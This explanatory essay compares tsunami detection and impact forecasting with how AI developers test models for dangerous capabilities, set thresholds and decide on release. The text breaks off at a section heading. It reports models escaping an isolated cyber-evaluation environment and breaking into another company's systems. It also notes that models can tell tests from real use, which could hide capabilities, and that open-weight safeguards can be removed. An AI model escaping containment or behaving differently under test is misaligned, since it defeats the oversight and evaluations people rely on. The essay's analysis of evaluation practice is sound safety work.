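# Why detecting a dangerous AI capability differs from forecasting how far its harms spread

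## What a tsunami warning and an AI risk assessment each have to predict

A tsunami is a series of long ocean waves, usually caused by an earthquake under the sea. Tsunami warning centres watch for such earthquakes around the clock and alert the coasts that the waves may reach. The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models now test them before release to see whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, or make a biological weapon. Both the warning centres and the companies have to judge whether something has happened that could lead to serious harm and, if it has, how much harm will follow, where, and to whom.

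Tsunami warning systems can detect an earthquake quickly because seismic waves travel 10 to 50 times faster than the tsunami. According to the National Research Council's *Tsunami Detection and Forecasting* (2011), part of a review of the US warning system, automatic methods locate an earthquake within a few minutes, to about 30 kilometres. Predicting the harm requires far more information. An emergency manager would ideally know, for each place in the tsunami's path, when the waves will arrive, when the largest will come, how far inland the water will reach, how long the danger will last and when people can go home. The earthquake's location alone is not enough to predict any of this, and its magnitude is a poor predictor even of the size of the wave.

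An AI developer may be in much the same position. A test can show that a model is able to find unknown flaws in software, but it does not measure how many hospitals would lose their records as a result.

### From the earthquake to the town

A hypothetical small coastal town has a harbour, a market street just above the high-tide line, a care home beside the market and a school on the hill. An earthquake ruptures the sea floor two thousand kilometres away. This earthquake is the *source event*, meaning the event that starts the chain of harm.

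*Propagation* is everything that happens between the source event and the town. *Tsunami Glossary 2019* (2019), from UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, explains that the waves speed up over deep water and slow down over shallow water. These changes in speed bend the waves' path and can focus their energy or spread it out. According to UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk, the waves can cross an ocean with little loss of energy, and they grow taller in shallow water. Two harbours equally far from the earthquake can therefore receive very different waves.

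PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a *hazard* as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause injury, damage or disruption. In the town, the hazard is water of a certain depth and speed in the market street. *Exposure*, as described in UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), means the people, buildings and other assets that lie where the hazard can reach them. The stallholders, the boats and the care home are exposed, but the school is not. *Vulnerability*, in UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), covers the conditions that make a person, community or system more susceptible to the hazard. A care home resident who cannot climb the hill unaided is more vulnerable than a stallholder who can run. *Impact* is the resulting harm, which here means the deaths and injuries, the wrecked boats and the months without income.

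Even a perfect forecast of the water would not predict the harm. The same wave kills far more people at noon on market day than at night, when the street is empty. Reichstein, Benson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* that a few weeks before the devastating floods of July 2021, similar weather struck north-eastern Germany with almost no impact, because the land there is flatter and its sandy soil soaks up rain. Weather services issued correct and timely warnings for the July flood in the Ahr valley, but the authorities did not foresee the damage. The World Meteorological Organization had asked forecasters to close this gap between predicting weather and predicting its effects in its 2015 guidelines, which PreventionWeb describes as a move from what the weather will be to what it might do.

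Forecasters of harm, unlike forecasters of waves, also have to account for the effects of the warning itself. If the town evacuates, fewer people are exposed, but the road up the hill may jam, and moving frail residents has its own risks. Reichstein and colleagues argue that an ideal system would estimate the harm both with and without the evacuation, which requires predicting how people will behave.

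### The same chain for an AI model

The terms apply to AI, though imperfectly. The source event is a model with a new *dangerous capability*, meaning an ability to do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. A capability can be impressive without being dangerous in this sense. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "dangerous" only for a capability that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

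Suppose a new model can find unknown software flaws and write the code to exploit them, and the town's clinic runs software with such a flaw. Propagation now includes whether the model is released, whether an attacker obtains it and gets past its safeguards, and whether the attacker exploits the flaw before someone repairs it. The hazard is the attack on the clinic's network. The clinic is exposed if the flawed program is open to the internet, and it is more vulnerable if it keeps no offline copy of its records. The impact is the cancelled operations and missed prescriptions.

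The comparison is weakest on how harm spreads. A tsunami's path depends on the shape of the sea floor, whereas an attacker can search for the worst-protected clinic in the country and target it. Defenders also act on what they learn, sometimes with the help of the same AI model.

### Capability evaluations and capability thresholds

The AI counterpart of the seismograph is the *capability evaluation*, a test, usually run before release, of whether a model has a particular dangerous capability. Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power grid, for example, so they set substitute tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They give the model the tools the tasks require and score how often it succeeds.

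A test score can determine what a developer does only if a rule links scores to actions. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. These usually contain *capability thresholds*, levels of capability at which the developer has committed to add safeguards or hold back release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a model is "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then apply safeguards and security controls. A model is "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Anthropic began with a similar design. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy tied each level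 of capability to required protections and committed it to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different version in February 2026.

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common type in developers' frameworks, and developers often use capability as a proxy for risk. This is like a coastal town basing its tsunami alarm on the earthquake rather than the expected flood.

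### How release changes what a developer can control

An AI developer chooses whether to release a model, while no one chooses whether an earthquake happens. The form of release largely determines how much control the developer keeps. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access to models released with all their code and training data. Four broader types are enough here.

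| Type of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Change the model, limit it or switch it off |
| Restricted access | Outside users whom the developer has chosen or vetted | Watch individual users and withdraw their access |
| Public service | Anyone with an account, through an app or a programming interface | Monitor use, ban accounts, correct the model for everyone at once or withdraw it |
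| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | Publish a corrected version, which users are free to ignore |

The big change comes when anyone can download a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make a trained model work. Such a model is called an *open-weight model*. With the other three types, the model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can see misuse and respond. Users can run an open-weight model unobserved and remove its safeguards with a little further training. Hosting sites such as GitHub can take down their own copies, which deters casual users, but they cannot remove copies that people have already saved. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If that gap holds, a capability that one company detects in a model it controls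 may soon appear in another company's open-weight model, which nobody controls.

Internal use also has risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS treats the incident as a case in which dangerous capability and loss of control occurred together. This complicates the comparison with tsunamis, because the harm began to spread during the test that was supposed to detect the dangerous capability.

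### The comparison as three claims

The idea that AI monitoring is in the position of a tsunami centre comes down to three claims, each of which evidence can support or undermine:

1. Monitors can detect the source event in time to act on it.
2. They cannot forecast the impact.
3. AI resembles tsunamis in both respects.

Detection could fail for both tsunamis and AI. Landslides and volcanic eruptions also cause tsunamis, sometimes without an earthquake that instruments can pick up, and a warning then has to wait until water-level gauges register the wave. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so an evaluation could miss a dangerous capability.

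How well a tsunami's impact can be forecast depends partly on distance from the earthquake, so the claim that impact cannot be forecast is too strong, at least for tsunamis. Far from the earthquake, there are hours in which to measure the passing wave and correct the computer models that predict its course. Close to the earthquake, the wave can come ashore before any sea-level instrument has registered it. The same tsunami may therefore be forecastable at one harbour but not at another. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that detection is more reliable than the forecast of impact, but this leaves open whether the forecast is good enough to act on, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know. The same question applies to AI, and the answer may well differ between, for example, fraud, which happens every day, and an engineered pandemic, which has never happened.

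The comparison could fail even if the other two claims held, because two forecasts can be equally uncertain for different reasons. Better sensors and sea-floor maps make a wave easier to predict, but it is far from obvious what would reduce the uncertainty about the intentions of unknown attackers. A tsunami is also over within a day or so, while a model stays in use for months or years, and people keep finding new uses for it.

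### When capability and expected harm give opposite advice

This matters because a developer or regulator has to choose what triggers a warning. One option is a capability threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast it with a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Other industries routinely use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might require that a model raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by no more than a stated number of percentage points.

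A simplified calculation shows how the two kinds of rule can diverge. Write the expected extra harm from a model in a year as

expected extra harm = *N* × Δ*p* × *L*

where *N* is the number of people who use the model to attempt an attack, Δ*p* is the amount by which it raises each one's chance of success, and *L* is the average loss from a successful attack. The term Δ*p* is a measure of *uplift*, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines as the advantage a determined user gains over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. (The formula leaves out people who would never have tried without the model, so it understates the harm if there are many of them.)

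Suppose, using invented numbers, that each successful attack causes an average loss of $50 million. Model A scores above the capability threshold and raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Its developer offers it only to vetted security firms, but two attackers a year still get access, so the expected extra harm is 2 × 0.10 × $50 million, or $10 million a year. Model B scores below the threshold and raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, but its weights are downloadable and 500 attackers a year use it, so the expected extra harm is 500 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $250 million a year. A rule that capped expected harm at $100 million a year would allow Model A and stop Model B, while a rule based only on capability would stop Model A and allow Model B. If Model A's developer published its weights and the same 500 attackers used it, the expected harm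 would rise to $2.5 billion a year, even though the model's test score would be unchanged.

The main argument against relying on capability alone is that a capability evaluation gives evidence about only one of the three terms, Δ*p*, and that evidence is indirect. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because attackers may never get access to the model or society may strengthen its defences first. The habit has persisted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework that describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and found that it gave no numerical probability for any specific risk.

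The counterargument is that nobody knows *N*, and for the gravest harms nobody knows *L* either. A rule that depends on made-up inputs is not obviously safer than a crude rule that depends on a measurement, and a company that may release a model only if its risk estimate is low has a reason to produce a low estimate. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. This seems sensible, but it still requires a forecast of harm at an earlier stage, because someone has to judge which level of capability corresponds to which level of harm.

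OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that this was its first model to reach the Critical level, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without a human directing it at every stage. OpenAI still released it broadly, with stronger protections against harmful use, after saying that it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. The company therefore placed conditions on the release instead of halting it. Whether those conditions were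 strict enough depends on how many attackers get past them and what they do next, and the evaluation that put Astra at the Critical level did not measure either.

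## How a tsunami forecast is made, and where it fails

After an earthquake, a tsunami centre forecasts flooding in six steps. It locates the earthquake and estimates its size, issues a first bulletin, measures the wave in the deep ocean, works out what movement of the sea floor would explain the measurements, computes how the wave will cross the ocean, and models the flooding at the coast. The steps differ greatly in speed and accuracy.

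### From the first tremor to the flooded street

Seismometers provide the first information. Selva, Lorito and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for early warning*, report that a first location and magnitude take three to eight minutes in the Mediterranean. The location is usually good, but the magnitude of a very large earthquake is much harder to get right. The geologist Lori Dengler (2025) explains why in *The Kamchatka tsunami from a U.S. perspective*. A great earthquake can last minutes rather than seconds, and echoes from deeper in the Earth muddle the record before the earthquake ends. Above magnitude 8.5, an early estimate can be wrong by a whole unit or more, and one unit means about 32 times as much energy.

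The centre issues its first bulletin before anyone has measured a wave. Many centres use a decision matrix, a table that converts the earthquake's magnitude, its location and the distance to each coast into an alert level. The matrix is fast but ignores the direction of the fault and the shape of the sea floor, both of which steer the wave. Other centres look up a wave height in a library of simulations.

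Arrival time is much easier to predict, because a tsunami's speed depends on the depth of the water and hardly at all on the size of the wave:

speed = √(*g* × depth)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. In 4,000 metres of water this gives about 200 metres a second, or 700 kilometres an hour. In 10 metres of water it gives about 36 kilometres an hour. With a map of the sea floor, forecasters can work out when the wave will arrive before they know whether it is ten centimetres high or ten metres.

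The tsunami's size becomes clearer once the wave passes a *DART buoy*, a deep-ocean station that measures the wave with a pressure recorder on the sea floor. An extra metre of water adds about a tenth of an atmosphere of pressure, and the recorder can detect a change in water height of about a centimetre under several kilometres of ocean. Ordinary wind waves have wavelengths too short to affect the pressure at that depth, so they do not hide the tsunami. When the pressure differs from what the tide should produce, the recorder starts reporting more often. It sends its readings by sound to a buoy moored above, which relays them to a satellite.

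A few buoys cannot show the wave everywhere, so forecasters use them to work backwards to the source. NOAA, the US agency that runs the country's tsunami warning centres, keeps a database of waves that it computed in advance, each from a standard amount of slip on one patch of fault. In the deep ocean, the real wave at any point is close to a weighted sum of these stored waves:

wave = *c*₁*G*₁ + *c*₂*G*₂ + *c*₃*G*₃ + …

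Each *G* is the stored wave from one patch, and each *c* is how much that patch slipped. The waves can be scaled and added together because a tsunami's height in the open ocean is tiny compared with the water's depth. Forecasters choose the values of *c* that best reproduce the buoy records. The same values then give the wave at every other point in the deep ocean, so forecasters don't have to simulate the crossing during the emergency.

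Near the shore, adding waves together no longer works. A rough substitute is Green's law, under which a wave's height grows with the fourth root of the ratio between the deeper and shallower water. Selva and colleagues use it to carry a wave from water 50 metres deep to water one metre deep, which multiplies its height by about 2.7. The calculation doesn't account for the shape of the bay, so a half-metre wave offshore always becomes 1.3 metres at the beach. A flood model on a fine grid is more accurate, and NOAA keeps such models ready for many places on the US coast.

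Computing time is no longer the main obstacle. During the 2025 Kamchatka tsunami, Koshimura, Mas and Adriano (*2025年カムチャツカ半島地震津波の特徴*) simulated flooding along Japan's Pacific coast on a 30-metre grid in nine minutes. They used the first published fault model, a single rectangle 505 kilometres long that slipped 16 metres everywhere, and a fine grid at the coast cannot make up for a source that crude.

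The March 2011 tsunami in Japan shows roughly how accurate the full procedure can be. According to *Inundation Modeling Lightning Talks* (2025), forecasters had an accurate flood forecast for Hawaii about six hours before the wave arrived, and forecasts of the maximum height were about 70% accurate at 32 US tide gauges. For Japan's own east coast, a model fitted to data from two buoys put the flooded area at 610 square kilometres, against a measured 533. That 14% error is small, but the model could still have been wrong about which streets flooded. The forecast also took an hour and a half, and by then the sea had reached many of the towns it destroyed.

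### The forecast as a probability

When Selva and colleagues published their method in 2021, warning centres gave a single height or band of heights for each coast and allowed for uncertainty by erring on the high side. The alternative that they propose is a *probabilistic tsunami forecast*, which gives the probability of each wave height at each place:

P(*X* > *x* | *E*) ≈ Σ P(*X* > *x* | *s*) P(*s* | *E*)

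*E* is the earthquake as measured so far. *X* is the greatest height the wave will reach at a particular place, and *x* is any height of interest, such as the top of a harbour wall. The sum runs over a large set of scenarios *s*, each describing an earthquake that might be the one under way.

P(*s* | *E*) is the probability that scenario *s* is a good description of what has just happened, and it changes from minute to minute. In the first ten minutes, it combines live estimates of magnitude and location with long-term knowledge of the region's faults, which supplies details not yet available from the seismometers, such as the angle of the fault.

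P(*X* > *x* | *s*) is the probability that the wave at that place will be higher than *x* if *s* is the right scenario. It does not depend on today's earthquake. Because the physics of long water waves is well understood and the sea floor does not change much, a centre can compute these probabilities years in advance and look them up when needed. Selva and colleagues use a Mediterranean library of millions of scenarios. For a 2003 earthquake off Algeria, their method selected about 15,000 of them, and such calculations take less than two minutes.

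Suppose that the small town from the previous section wants to know whether the wave will exceed one metre in its harbour. With invented numbers and only three scenarios, the calculation looks like this:

| Scenario | Chance of more than 1 m in the harbour | Weight after 10 minutes | Weight after the first buoy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 8.0 | 2% | 50% | 5% |
| Magnitude 8.4 | 15% | 30% | 25% |
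| Magnitude 8.8 | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| **Overall chance** | | **about 20%** | **about 53%** |

The buoy reading changes only the weights. The chances in the second column were in the library before the earthquake.

In *Dynamic management of uncertainty in rapid tsunami forecasting*, Cordrie, Selva and colleagues (2025) developed a working method for this kind of updating, which reweights the original scenarios as seismic and ocean data come in. They tested it on Chile's magnitude 8.8 earthquake of 2010 and on several real and synthetic Mediterranean events. The forecasts stayed accurate and generally became more precise. Measurements of the tsunami near its source improved the forecasts more than better estimates of how the fault had moved did.

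Even when forecasters know the scenario, the tsunami's height is uncertain. To allow for crude maps, simplified faults and harbours that are hard to model, Selva and colleagues spread each simulated height over a wide range. If the simulation gives one metre, they leave roughly a one-in-three chance that the true height is below 0.37 metres or above 2.7 metres. A range this wide makes a forecast easier to get right. The method passed its statistical tests on 13 Mediterranean earthquakes, but seven of those produced no measurable tsunami, so the 2010 Chilean tsunami, where it also did well, is the more demanding test. Tonini, Volpe and colleagues have since extended the approach to the whole world in *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for earthquakes at global scale* (2026).

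### Kamchatka, July 2025

On 29 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. It was the world's largest since the 2011 earthquake in Japan, according to the National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami*.

The people closest to the Kamchatka earthquake had to act on the worst information. *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka*, a timeline of the local response, shows that the regional centre declared a warning within about six minutes, based on an initial magnitude estimate of 7.0. That estimate was far too low, but the warning was right. The first waves registered on the coast about 37 minutes after the earthquake, and at one weather station they were three to four metres high.

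The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii serves countries around the Pacific. *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*, by its director, Chip McCreery, describes how the centre's estimates changed after the earthquake. At about 10 minutes, the centre estimated a magnitude of 8.0 and warned of a threat to Russia and Japan, but did not forecast wave heights. At 52 minutes, it raised the magnitude to 8.7, which means about 11 times as much energy, and issued a forecast for the north-west Pacific. It issued a forecast for the entire Pacific at 1 hour 43 minutes. It raised the magnitude to 8.8 only after almost seven hours, and saw no need to change the forecast.

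Meanwhile the wave had crossed the nearest DART buoy, where the reading peaked at 0.85 metres about 35 minutes after the earthquake. NOAA describes this as the second-largest reading that any DART buoy has recorded. About an hour and a half after the earthquake, NOAA's researchers had estimated the tsunami's source by fitting it to data from this buoy and two others. The fitted source consisted of nine patches of fault, with weights between 1.1 and 11.4, and the wave computed from it agreed well with buoys farther away. This was a research exercise, run alongside the official Pacific-wide forecasts. Those started from seismic estimates of how the fault had moved, and McCreery notes that the one that best matched the buoys assumed the wrong type of movement. A forecast can evidently fit the measurements well and still be wrong about the source. The Seismological Society of America's *Tsunami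 from Massive Kamchatka Earthquake Captured by Satellite* describes later work in which researchers used buoy data to lengthen the estimated rupture from 300 to 400 kilometres.

The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. The heights for Hawaii and Ecuador come from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *PTWC Tsunami Threat Message* (2025). For Japan, the forecasts come from AFP's *Japan warns of tsunami waves up to 1m after quake* (2025) and BSS's *Japan upgrades tsunami warning to 3 metres* (2025), and the observations come from the Japan Meteorological Agency (2025). The forecasts for Severo-Kurilsk, a Russian town near the source, come from Nishimae's *NWPTAC Responses to the Earthquake originated 29 July 2025* (2025). The observed height there comes from another article by Dengler, *A closer look at the Kamchatka tsunami* (2025), and the Californian forecast comes from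 her article on the United States.

| Place | Forecast height | Observed height |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1 to 3 m on some coasts | 1.74 m at Kahului, 0.11 m at Honokohau |
| Japan | Up to 1 m, then up to 3 m | 1.41 m at Kuji, 1.0 m or less elsewhere |
| Ecuador | More than 3 m on some coasts, in the first Pacific-wide forecast | 1.04 m at Baltra, in the Galapagos |
| Del Norte County, California | About 0.9 to 1.8 m | 1.13 m at Crescent City |
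| Severo-Kurilsk, Russia | 0.3 to 1 m, then 1 to 3 m, then 5 to 10 m | About 5 to 11 m in the area |

The forecast for Hawaii was good. Eight minutes after the earthquake, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) told the state's emergency managers to expect any first wave at 7:17 in the evening, and waves began to arrive at about 7:10. The highest gauge reading fell within the forecast range. But that range covered the whole state, so it did not show how wave heights would differ between bays. On Kauai, the water rose 1.17 metres at Hanalei and 0.23 metres at Nawiliwili.

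The revised forecast was too high for almost every gauge in Japan. Lorito, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Limited impact of the July 29, 2025 Kamchatka tsunami*, attribute the modest waves on distant shores mainly to relatively deep slip on the fault, which put less energy into the water than forecasters had allowed for. But some of the slip was shallow and reached the ocean trench, so the waves close to Kamchatka were about as high as those of a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 1952. Forecasters could not have predicted either the modest distant waves or the high local ones from the earthquake's magnitude alone.

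The danger also lasted a long time. At Sendai, the largest wave came nearly 12 hours after the first. Waves that had bounced off a chain of undersea mountains reached Japan from around midday on 30 July. Waves reflected from South America arrived on 1 August, after the Japan Meteorological Agency had lifted its last advisory.

Severo-Kurilsk shows that a good forecast can come too late. Japan's regional advisory centre produced the three forecasts in the table after about 20 minutes, 1 hour 24 minutes and 1 hour 54 minutes. Only the third was high enough, and the centre issued it nine minutes after the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's estimated arrival time for the first wave.

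### The evacuations, and the argument over Hawaii

Dengler reports that Japan issued evacuation warnings for more than two million people. Nobody died in the waves, but one woman died when her car went off a cliff on the way to higher ground. Ten people in Hokkaido were injured while evacuating, and eleven others suffered heat exhaustion in temperatures above 100°F (38°C). The Japan Meteorological Agency's *2025年７月30日 ロシア、カムチャツカ半島東方沖の地震* (2025) lists fewer casualties, with one dead and 12 injured as of 1 August. On either count, the known casualties in Japan came from the response to the forecast or from the heat.

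In Hawaii, people argued about whether officials had overstated the threat. The centre put the whole state under a warning 1 hour 18 minutes after the earthquake, according to McCreery's *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, and lowered it to an advisory about three and a half hours after the first waves arrived. Steven Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argued that the centre had forecast the waves accurately but the state's civil defence officials had ignored the detail in its forecast. They sounded sirens everywhere, including on south shores where, he wrote, no discernible waves appeared. Hospitals cancelled surgery, airlines cancelled flights and traffic jammed. He feared that people would take the next warning less seriously. One reader replied that tsunamis are known to wrap around the islands, that bays can amplify them, and that deep-ocean readings cannot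 determine what will happen on a particular beach.

Businger is right that the height forecast was accurate, but he seems too hard on the civil defence officials. The centre warned them that wave heights "cannot be predicted" and that "all shores are at risk no matter which direction they face." Yet 27 minutes earlier it had sent other governments a forecast of one to three metres for Hawaii, and its staff had model forecasts for individual harbours such as Hilo and Kahului. Waves did reach the south shores, measuring 0.33 metres at Honolulu and 0.42 metres at Port Allen. Waves of that height can endanger swimmers and boats, but they are a weak reason to send people inland throughout the island.

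Part of the disagreement is about the size of the area that a warning covers. The warning was justified for the state as a whole but too strong for much of the south coast. California had the same problem. Dengler explains that US centres must give a single alert level to each stretch of coast between fixed breakpoints. The alert level therefore can't reflect local differences within a stretch, even when the forecast includes them. Most of Humboldt County's coast went under a warning because surges might have reached five feet in one town, Trinidad, although waves higher than a foot were unlikely along most of that coast. Many people there who were not in danger received phone alerts that read "You are in danger."

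### Four ways for a forecast to fail

Distance is the most common problem. Off Kamchatka, the nearest buoy reading peaked about two minutes before the first waves registered on the coast, so it could not have helped anyone there. In the equation, P(*s* | *E*) is still spread over many scenarios when the water arrives. Newer buoys report sooner, and satellite positioning can measure how far the land has moved. But people on the nearest coasts may have only minutes, and strong shaking may be their only timely warning.

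In Japan in 2011, the tsunami forecast was too low because the first estimate of the earthquake's magnitude was too low. Three minutes after the earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency estimated a magnitude of 7.9 and forecast waves of six metres for Miyagi prefecture and three metres for neighbouring Iwate and Fukushima. The agency had given almost no weight to the scenario that occurred. The true magnitude was about 9.0, which is about 45 times as much energy, and the water rose above ten metres in many places. The agency raised its forecast 28 minutes after the earthquake, once offshore instruments had registered the wave, but power cuts kept the new figures from many people. About 18,000 people died or went missing. Since 2011, the agency has changed its first warnings for the very largest earthquakes to use words such as "huge" until it has a reliable magnitude.

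Harbours cause a different kind of error. Water in a harbour sloshes at a natural rhythm, and the sloshing builds up if the incoming waves match it. After the 2003 Algerian earthquake, the sea rose more than expected in harbours in Spain's Balearic Islands. Selva and colleagues found that several observations from the western Mediterranean lay in the upper tail of their forecast, and that even models built years later, with much better knowledge of the earthquake, missed some peaks. Here P(*s* | *E*) can be right while P(*X* > *x* | *s*) is too coarse. More detailed maps and finer grids would help.

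Forecasts fail more badly when the true source is missing from the set of scenarios. In December 2018, part of the Indonesian volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea. No large earthquake set off an alarm, so the tsunami struck at night without warning, and more than 400 people died. Indonesian officials at first told the public that it was a high tide. In January 2022, the eruption of an undersea volcano in Tonga sent a pressure wave through the atmosphere, which raised waves in the ocean. These waves travelled faster than an ordinary tsunami and reached Japan hours earlier than the usual calculation predicted, although arrival time is normally the most dependable part of the forecast. The Japan Meteorological Agency had announced that it expected no damage, and it issued a warning only after a gauge had registered a wave of more than a metre.

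Reweighting the scenarios in a forecast cannot correct for one that is missing. Selva and colleagues say their equation applies in principle to landslides and volcanoes, but the details of these sources are harder to get in real time. The range of possible sources is also less well known, which makes a library of scenarios harder to build. The ICG/PTWS's *Report of WG 2 Tsunami Detection, Warning and Dissemination* (2025) lists a task team on tsunamis from volcanoes, so the Pacific's warning bodies are at least working on the gap.

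### From water height to damage

Engineers can partly predict damage from water height by using fragility curves, which give the probability that a certain type of building will suffer a certain degree of damage at a given depth. They derive the curves from surveys after earlier tsunamis. The curves are imperfect guides to later tsunamis because speed and floating debris matter as well as depth, and a curve from one country may not suit the houses of another. In harbours, strong currents can wreck boats even when the water hardly rises.

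For the step from hazard to harm, the World Meteorological Organization's 2015 guidelines distinguish forecasts by how much they take into account:

- A general forecast covers only the hazard. For the small town it might read: "Waves of up to two metres are likely between seven and eight this evening."
- An *impact-based* forecast adds vulnerability, and so describes what the hazard is likely to do: "The waves are likely to sink small boats and flood ground floors near the harbour."
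- An *impact forecast* adds exposure as well: "Water is likely to enter the care home, where 40 residents cannot leave without help."

Tsunami bulletins mostly remain at the first level. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sorts coasts by wave height and uses the same paragraph on potential impacts for every country. *Real-Time Automated Forecasting System for Tsunami Hazard and Exposure Reports* (2025) describes an attempt to go further, a system from Peru's National University of Engineering that combines a wave simulation with maps of what lies in the wave's path and produces a report within minutes. The report covers what the water may reach, but it does not estimate the losses.

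An estimate of a tsunami's losses would also need to account for where people have built and how they respond to warnings, as the 2025 Kamchatka tsunami shows. Severo-Kurilsk lost at least 4,000 people in the 1952 tsunami, by one Soviet count, and the survivors rebuilt the town on higher ground. In 2025 the water damaged the town's harbour and a fish-processing plant but killed nobody, though Dengler notes that it would have flooded the old site. At Crescent City, about 70% of the fishing fleet left the harbour within roughly two hours of the advisory, so a loss estimate based on the usual number of boats would have been out of date before the wave arrived.

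Tsunamis therefore only partly fit the comparison with AI. After a large, distant earthquake, warning centres can accurately forecast the wave in the open ocean and predict its arrival to within minutes. They forecast height and flooding at a given harbour less accurately, though often well enough to justify an evacuation. Losses are the hardest to forecast, because they depend on where people live and what they do when they hear the warning. Detection is also less complete than the comparison suggests. Instruments registered the Kamchatka earthquake almost at once, but the Pacific centre took 52 minutes to produce an estimate close to its true size.

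## How dangerous AI capabilities are detected

Someone has to think of a dangerous AI capability before anyone can test for it. No instrument records new capabilities automatically, the way seismometers record large earthquakes. A model's abilities emerge during training, and developers do not program them one by one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what a model can do before they test it, and sometimes still do not know afterward.

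### From a named threat to a decision

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the usual evaluation as four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do those tasks, and trigger some action if it can. Every step involves choices that affect the result. In April 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, examined Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic.

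The threat tested was an attacker who already has some access to a company's network and tries to take over the rest. Defining the threat this narrowly makes the test possible but limits what the result covers. A model could do well on this test and still be poor at gaining the initial access, or the reverse.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of stand-in task. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a real attack needs dozens of steps in a row, so the institute also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to work through from beginning to end. For this evaluation it used The Last Ones, a 32-step range that it estimates would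 take a human 20 hours.

The evaluators then gave Mythos Preview access to the network, an explicit instruction to attack it, and up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, that the model reads or writes.) Because the model had been told to attack, the test measured its ability to do so, not its inclination.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of the ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model. Whether this was a modest advance or a dramatic one depends on the score: the average rose by about a third, while the number of complete takeovers went from none to three. Even three in ten may understate the danger, because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, then

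chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.3 of succeeding, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 83%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody at the company notices the failed ones.

Comparing a test result with a capability threshold takes judgement, because the threshold may be defined in words rather than as a number. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Someone has to decide whether success on a particular simulated network meets that definition.

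The last step is to choose safeguards, which need their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists assessing safeguards as a separate stage from assessing capabilities. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran jailbreak tests, which check whether a model can be made to give help it is supposed to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set a stricter boundary for accounts it considers high-risk.

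### What the simulated networks showed in 2026

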